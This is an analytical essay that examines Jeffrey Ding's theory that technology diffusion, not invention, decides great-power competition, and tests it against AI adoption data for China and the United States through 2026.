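In his 2023 Senate testimony, Ding cited research by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, which found that measures of how widely technical information spread, such as the number of books published on a technology, tracked later productivity better than research and development (R&D) spending or patenting rates did. The finding supports Ding's choice of indicators, but it does not explain why one great power overtakes another.

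In a 2023 article on the diffusion deficit, Ding compared two rising powers. The United States before the First World War was better at adopting technology than at inventing it, and the Soviet Union after the Second World War was the reverse. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on R&D than any other country. It launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, but the United States built a large commercial economy around satellites.

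Ding argues that Soviet planners could order factories to meet production targets but gave them little reason to adopt new methods on their own. Observers who judged the country by its research therefore overestimated its prospects. The Soviet case is good evidence that high research spending can coexist with weak adoption, but it is weaker evidence about China, whose companies compete in markets and can profit from better production methods. Central planning also damaged the Soviet economy in many other ways, so it is unclear from this case how much of the decline came from slow adoption.

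### Electricity and military power

Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to war in *Engines of Power* (2021; journal version 2023). They used electricity as a case to study how a general-purpose technology changes armed forces, whereas studies of military innovation usually examine specific weapons, such as aircraft carriers or nuclear bombs.

Electricity had many military uses. Searchlights helped warships fight at night, electric motors turned gun turrets and drove submarines underwater, and radio let commanders direct distant fleets. Cheap electricity also let industry produce the large quantities of aluminium that aircraft manufacturers needed.

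Electricity changed armed forces slowly because they had to redesign equipment and retrain people, as factory owners did, and because some of the benefits came only after civilian industry had electrified. Ding's *Research*, an annotated list of his publications, summarises the effects as "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". They favour armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology. Ding and Dafoe conclude that AI will plausibly transform armed forces in the same way, so a country's wider AI industry should matter more than being first to field a particular system.

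The comparison works best for uses that require many units to change how they operate, such as logistics, maintenance and planning. It works less well for cyberattacks, because a small team with a sufficiently capable AI system could attack foreign networks without waiting for the rest of the armed forces to reorganise. An early lead in AI might therefore bring a quick advantage. Ding told the Senate that his diffusion argument applied mainly to economic competition, and that measures of innovation might rightly take priority when the concern is military power.

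### Does the history apply to AI?

Drezner objected that the theory is useful only in hindsight unless someone can identify general-purpose technologies in advance. Twenty years ago many people expected nanotechnology to be one. Ding replied that patents offer an early, imperfect guide. Patents that cite machine-learning patents, for example, come from a much wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology patents. In the China Leadership Monitor he also cited a study of job advertisements that found machine learning was more likely to be a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. This is reasonable evidence that AI belongs in the category, but it does not show how quickly AI will spread.

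A deeper problem is that invention and adoption often go together, as Ding acknowledged in his testimony. The country that pioneers a technology has a head start in using it, and rivals may lack the practical knowledge to copy it. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two accounts only when a country is much better at one than the other, which further reduces the number of useful cases. Ding also cited an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in high-income countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. But that estimate is for the typical rich country, and the share may be much lower for the technological leader.

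Wei and Solingen wanted Ding to explain more clearly which institutions make skill infrastructure effective. Otherwise, they warned, researchers may infer that a country had good institutions just because a technology spread there. Ding conceded that he had not specified these institutions. He wrote that their form changed, from night lectures to computer science degrees, but that they continued to widen engineering knowledge. This lets the theory cover two centuries but also makes it harder to refute. Drezner thought the book had neglected why some governments build better institutions than others. Ding was tentative on this too, suggesting that decentralised systems may adapt faster and that training policies lack strong lobbies because their benefits are so widely shared.

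The largest dispute is over how quickly AI will affect the economy. Ding told The New Bazaar in December 2024 that a significant effect would take several decades. The main counterargument he had heard, from people in US national security, was that AI systems might improve themselves rapidly and give one country the equivalent of 100 million programmers. He replied that people would still have to deploy and monitor such systems, and organisations would still have to change how they work. He did not claim to have settled the matter, and called for combining historical comparison with the views of people inside AI companies.

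His reply is stronger for ordinary businesses than for AI research. A hospital or factory has to change its procedures, check the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes, however capable the software is. AI developers face fewer of these obstacles when they use AI to improve their own systems. AI could therefore advance very quickly at the frontier and still spread slowly elsewhere.

Ding made a more specific forecast to The GW Hatchet: "We shouldn't see productivity payoffs, significant ones, before 2030." The forecast is undecided as of December 2026. A large rise in productivity across the economy before 2030, with good evidence that AI caused it, would prove it wrong.

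AI might also do the engineering work that Ding's theory expects people to do. Wei and Solingen asked whether AI's ability to replace workers makes it different from earlier technologies, and the New Bazaar's interviewer asked whether skills other than engineering might matter more. Ding accepted that creativity, communication and knowledge of the humanities could become important, but he still emphasised engineering because it turns good practice into standard methods that less specialised people can use.

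This objection has become stronger since 2024, as AI agents have taken on more programming. If companies can rent engineering skill from an AI provider, a shortage of engineers holds a country back less. Access to computing power and the best models then matters more, as does managers' willingness to reorganise. The effect on Ding's theory depends on who controls the models. Cheap, widely available models would help countries that did not invent them, as his theory predicts. But if one country could restrict access, its lead in invention would also let it control adoption elsewhere, which is closer to the leading-sector account.

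### What would count against the theory

The clearest evidence against the theory would be a country that dominated AI development, used AI in only a few industries, and still gained a lasting lead in productivity across its economy. A country that used AI much more widely and deeply than its rivals for decades, but whose productivity grew no faster than theirs, would also count against the theory. A country that adopted AI widely despite having few trained engineers would undermine only the claim about skill infrastructure. Rapid gains would contradict Ding's timetable, but if they came from wide adoption, they would support his view of what makes countries powerful.

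A few years of data cannot settle the question, because the theory predicts little effect on productivity at first. Weak growth in the 2020s would be consistent with either a general-purpose technology that spreads slowly or a technology that never raises productivity. Recessions, trade policy and changes in the workforce can also hide a modest effect. Early adoption figures can mislead because a company may buy an AI service without changing how it works. The historian Victor Seow has asked a related question: whose measures should define successful adoption?

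Whether Ding's theory holds for AI is therefore unsettled. The historical cases, particularly Japan's, give good reason not to treat leadership in a new industry as proof that a country will overtake its rivals. But they do not show that skill infrastructure was the main cause of past changes in power, or that AI will take as long to spread as electricity did.

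## Adoption figures behind the "diffusion deficit", before and after DeepSeek

In 2023 Ding applied this theory to China, arguing that analysts who judged the country by its research and patents overlooked its diffusion deficit and so overestimated how long its rise would last. He made the case in a journal article, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024), first published online in 2023, and in two rounds of testimony in Washington that year. Most of his evidence predates ChatGPT and concerns digital technology in general, not AI.

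### How Ding measured the deficit

Ding's main measurement uses the 2020 edition of the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. He sorted indicators from the index into two groups and averaged each country's world rankings within each group, so a lower average is better.

| Group | Examples of indicators | China | United States |
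|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | Quality of the top three universities; R&D spending of the top three companies | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | Links between businesses and universities | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China nearly matched the United States on innovation but ranked 20 places behind it on diffusion. Both countries ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, China by 33.4 places and the United States by 15.0. The choice of indicators probably explains some of the drop in both countries, because a large country has more universities and companies from which to draw a top three, but its size doesn't help an ordinary business adopt new technology. The 18.4-place difference between the two drops is therefore the better measure of China's particular weakness.

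The result also depends on how Ding sorted the indicators. Links between businesses and universities help produce technology as well as spread it, so another analyst could reasonably put them in the innovation group. If each group had ten indicators and China ranked 100th on one in the diffusion group, moving that indicator to the innovation group would change China's average ranks to 21.6 for innovation and 41.3 for diffusion, cutting the gap from 33.4 places to 19.7.

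Averaging ranks also discards the distances between countries. Twenty places may separate countries with almost identical scores or very different ones. China's low diffusion rank may also partly reflect its stage of development, since poorer countries usually have less of most technologies. A comparison with other middle-income countries would have been a fairer test of whether China was unusually bad at adoption.

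### Cloud computing, internet access and universities

The best supporting evidence concerns cloud computing, which lets companies rent computing power and software instead of running their own. Ding told the Senate that over 85% of US firms used it in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. This is a direct measure of business adoption, and many companies get their AI through the cloud, but the figures were already five years old when he gave them to the Senate. In his 2024 essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding attributed the low Chinese rate partly to government censorship and rules on where companies may store data, which cut small businesses off from foreign services. He added that large state-owned companies worried about data security.

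He also cited a UN index of access to and use of information technology in which China came 83rd and the United States 16th. That ranking dates from 2017 and covers whole populations, so it is weak evidence about Chinese companies' use of software. A more relevant Chinese report from 2020 found that fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations.

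Ding's comparison of universities is weaker. He counted those that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference in 2020–2021, and found 29 in China and 159 in the United States. The count ignores how many students each university trains. It also measures research, although his theory stresses the training of ordinary engineers, so it would exclude the kind of American community college he wanted the government to support.

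His evidence on general education fits the theory better. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (February 2023), Ding noted that in 2018 China spent a smaller share of its GDP on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on R&D. He added that Chinese universities had quickly adopted a new AI major after the education ministry approved it in 2018, but that it was too early to judge the results.

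The claim that China had a diffusion deficit around 2020 is partly right. The cloud figures and the survey of smaller firms support it, but Ding's index ranks cannot show how large the deficit was.

### What Ding said after DeepSeek

Ding made his main concession in the 2024 essay, before DeepSeek's V3 and R1 drew attention to the company. He accepted that Chinese labs had become more competitive and that some of their models beat Western ones on certain benchmarks. He shifted his emphasis to what he called an "implementation gap". Chinese companies found that general models performed poorly on specialised industrial tasks, cost too much to adapt and were hard to compare with one another. He noted that other countries had the same problem. In a 2024 survey, only 7% of American respondents used ChatGPT every day.

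Ding held to his thesis after DeepSeek's success, restating it in the podcast interview with Kuo in March 2025, two months after R1. A month later he was more cautious, telling Wang (2025) in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* that it was "still too early to tell" whether China would adopt AI effectively at scale. He still thought the United States was better placed, because more of its institutions could train ordinary AI engineers and its universities worked more closely with industry.

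By early 2026 Ding had become much more critical of American policy. In 2023 he had advised the Senate to "keep calm" and called the status quo a defensible option. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he described the competition as a "diffusion marathon" that would last decades, and said the Trump administration had done far more to harm America's ability to spread AI than to help it. He gave the administration some credit for recognising slow adoption as a bottleneck, but compared its plan to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bled to death. This changes his assessment, because the American advantage now depends on policies he thinks are getting worse.

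Ding also followed DeepSeek in his newsletter, ChinAI. In *China's Compute Year in Review*, he translated a Chinese account of the "all-in-one machines" of early 2025, servers that vendors sold with a model already installed. The machines were meant to make it easy for companies to adopt DeepSeek, but the excitement lasted only four months. In April 2026, Ding (2026) published eight lessons from the previous year in issue 353 and covered DeepSeek's V4 model in issue 356, *DeepSeek as Road Builder*.

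Ding defended the deficit thesis most forcefully in issue 360, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, on 26 May 2026. Anthropic had warned in a policy paper that China could take the lead if its models stayed close to American ones, and that armed forces could deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. Ding replied that his research "thoroughly debunks" the idea that China would win on adoption if its models were as good as American ones. His main evidence was that Chinese businesses still adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. He gave no year for that figure, so it may be only slightly more recent than the 2018 comparison.

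In the same issue he allowed that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it began improving itself. He doubted it, citing an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. They had to redesign their jobs around supervising AI agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor output. Ding argued that a whole economy would need much longer to make such changes. The example supports his point that people must reorganise their work, but it shows that a small team can do so quickly. One reader objected that he had not taken the prospect of rapid improvement seriously.

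### The "AI Plus" policy

In 2024 Ding wrote that the Chinese government, like many foreign analysts, focused too much on innovation. Government policy has since moved towards his view. "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through every sector, first appeared in the government's 2024 work report. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) reports that the recommendations for China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) make AI Plus a formal part of national strategy and treat AI as a general-purpose technology.

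In August 2025 the State Council set the main targets, which are more than 70% uptake of AI-enabled devices and software agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Meeting them is easier than achieving the kind of adoption Ding has in mind, because a factory that buys AI-enabled devices counts towards the targets even if it runs its production line as before. Targets also give officials and companies a reason to report high numbers, so independent surveys will be better evidence of whether the policy works.

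### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

| Measure | China | United States | Main obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using generative AI | 42.8% (December 2025) | 54.6% | Whole population in China, working-age adults in the US |
| Firms using AI | 47.5% (2025) | Just under 10% (August 2025) | Industrial firms in China, firms of all kinds in the US |
| Firms using cloud computing | Half the US rate, according to Ding in 2026 | No figure given | Year unknown |
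| Share of new industrial robots worldwide, 2024 | 54% | About 6% | China has a much larger manufacturing sector |

Consumer use of generative AI has grown quickly in China. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users in June 2025, more than twice as many as six months earlier. It surveyed 30,000 people in 31 provinces, according to The Digital Insider's *China's generative AI user base doubles to 515 million in six months* (2025). China Innovation Watch (2026) reported a total of 602 million by December. Growth slowed from about 266 million new users in the first half of the year to 87 million in the second.

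The American lead in the table may exist only because the two rates cover different populations. About two-thirds of Chinese people are of working age. If they make up 85% of China's AI users, the Chinese working-age rate is 42.8 × 0.85 ÷ 0.667, or about 54.6%, the same as the American rate. If they make up more, China leads. The figures show that China has no large deficit in consumer access, but they don't measure how much people rely on AI, because neither rate distinguishes daily users from people who have tried it once. Ding had always made an exception for consumer technology such as mobile payments, where he agreed that China had done well.

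Business use matters more to his argument, but the data on it are poor. China AI Dispatch's *The Price War Is Over* reports that AI use among Chinese industrial companies rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. The estimate comes from IDC, a market research company, and China's economic planning agency has publicised it. A fivefold rise in one year is too fast to reflect deep changes in how factories work. It more likely includes companies that had only begun to use some AI tool, and a change of sample or definition could also have contributed. The American figure comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks firms of every size whether they used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Many of these firms are very small, which lowers the rate. The two figures therefore don't show that Chinese companies are five times as likely as American ones to use AI.

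The volume of use suggests that China is ahead, but it doesn't show how widely companies have adopted AI. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), puts Chinese use at about 140 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) a day. A few popular apps could account for much of that total. The total is separate from reports of Chinese models' popularity on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Chinese models handle only one to two trillion tokens a day there, and many of the users are abroad.

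Cloud spending would be a poor substitute for the missing data on cloud adoption. In March 2026 Alibaba and Baidu raised their prices for AI computing by 34%, and Tencent announced a 5% increase in April. Higher prices can raise total spending even if no more companies start using the cloud. They also make adoption harder for the small firms that concern Ding most.

Robots are the clearest evidence against Ding. In both of his 2023 testimonies, he used reports from 2019 and 2020 to list industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. Yet the International Federation of Robotics had announced in December 2022 that China had overtaken the United States in robots per manufacturing worker. Unlike the 54% share of new installations, that measure adjusts for the size of China's manufacturing sector. Ding's claim about robots was therefore wrong by the time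 he made it. The spread of robots shows that Chinese manufacturers can adopt expensive production technology on a very large scale, but it doesn't prove that AI will follow, because most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI.

Productivity data cannot yet settle the argument. In the 2024 essay, Ding reported that China's total factor productivity grew 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.7% a year in the decade after it. He also cited an estimate that growth was below zero from 2010 to 2017. Ding blamed the slowdown on inefficient infrastructure spending and noted that productivity growth had slowed in other countries too, though the slowdown is also consistent with China struggling to use new technology well. All of these figures predate the current generation of AI, and Ding expects productivity gains from it only after a long process of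 diffusion.

### Chinese models abroad

Chinese models have spread widely outside China. According to The Wire China, by mid-2025 developers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, were downloading more models from China than from any other country. Perplexity, an American AI search company, has offered its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) found at least a minor shift towards Chinese models among American companies, which like the models' low prices and the control that open weights offer. OpenAI and Anthropic still dominate the American business market.

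This success is evidence of innovation capacity more than of diffusion capacity, which concerns adoption in a country's own economy. An American company that builds a product on a Chinese model may add to American productivity. China could still gain influence and revenue, even if its own companies were slow to adopt AI. A discussion published by Harvard Kennedy School raised the possibility that DeepSeek and Huawei would build a combined system of models, chips and applications and export it to developing countries, where low prices matter most.

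### Is China now adopting AI faster?

The argument that China is ahead rests partly on cost. China Innovation Watch estimates that for large business workloads, DeepSeek's V3.2 costs about one twenty-fifth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Asia Society describes open-source AI as a contest decided by adoption, and Chinese companies are among the leaders in open-weight models. The Chinese government also promotes adoption in every sector, and the country's manufacturing industry has already automated quickly. If the price of models was the main obstacle in 2023, much of the deficit Ding described should now be shrinking.

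But price may no longer be the main obstacle. The Wire China attributes China's low adoption to weak demand rather than short supply, since companies and consumers already have plenty of good Chinese tools. *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, finds that manufacturers struggle to choose suitable tasks, prepare their data, connect AI to existing systems and measure whether it pays. Engineers do most of that work, so the finding supports Ding's emphasis on skills. It also helps explain why machines with DeepSeek preinstalled lost their appeal so quickly.

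The evidence doesn't settle whether China still has a diffusion deficit in AI, as Ding claims. Consumer use and robots count against a general weakness in adoption, but reports from manufacturers suggest that many companies have done little more than buy the technology. Surveying Chinese and American firms of similar size with the same questions, including which tasks they have changed with AI, would test the claim much better than any of the figures now available.
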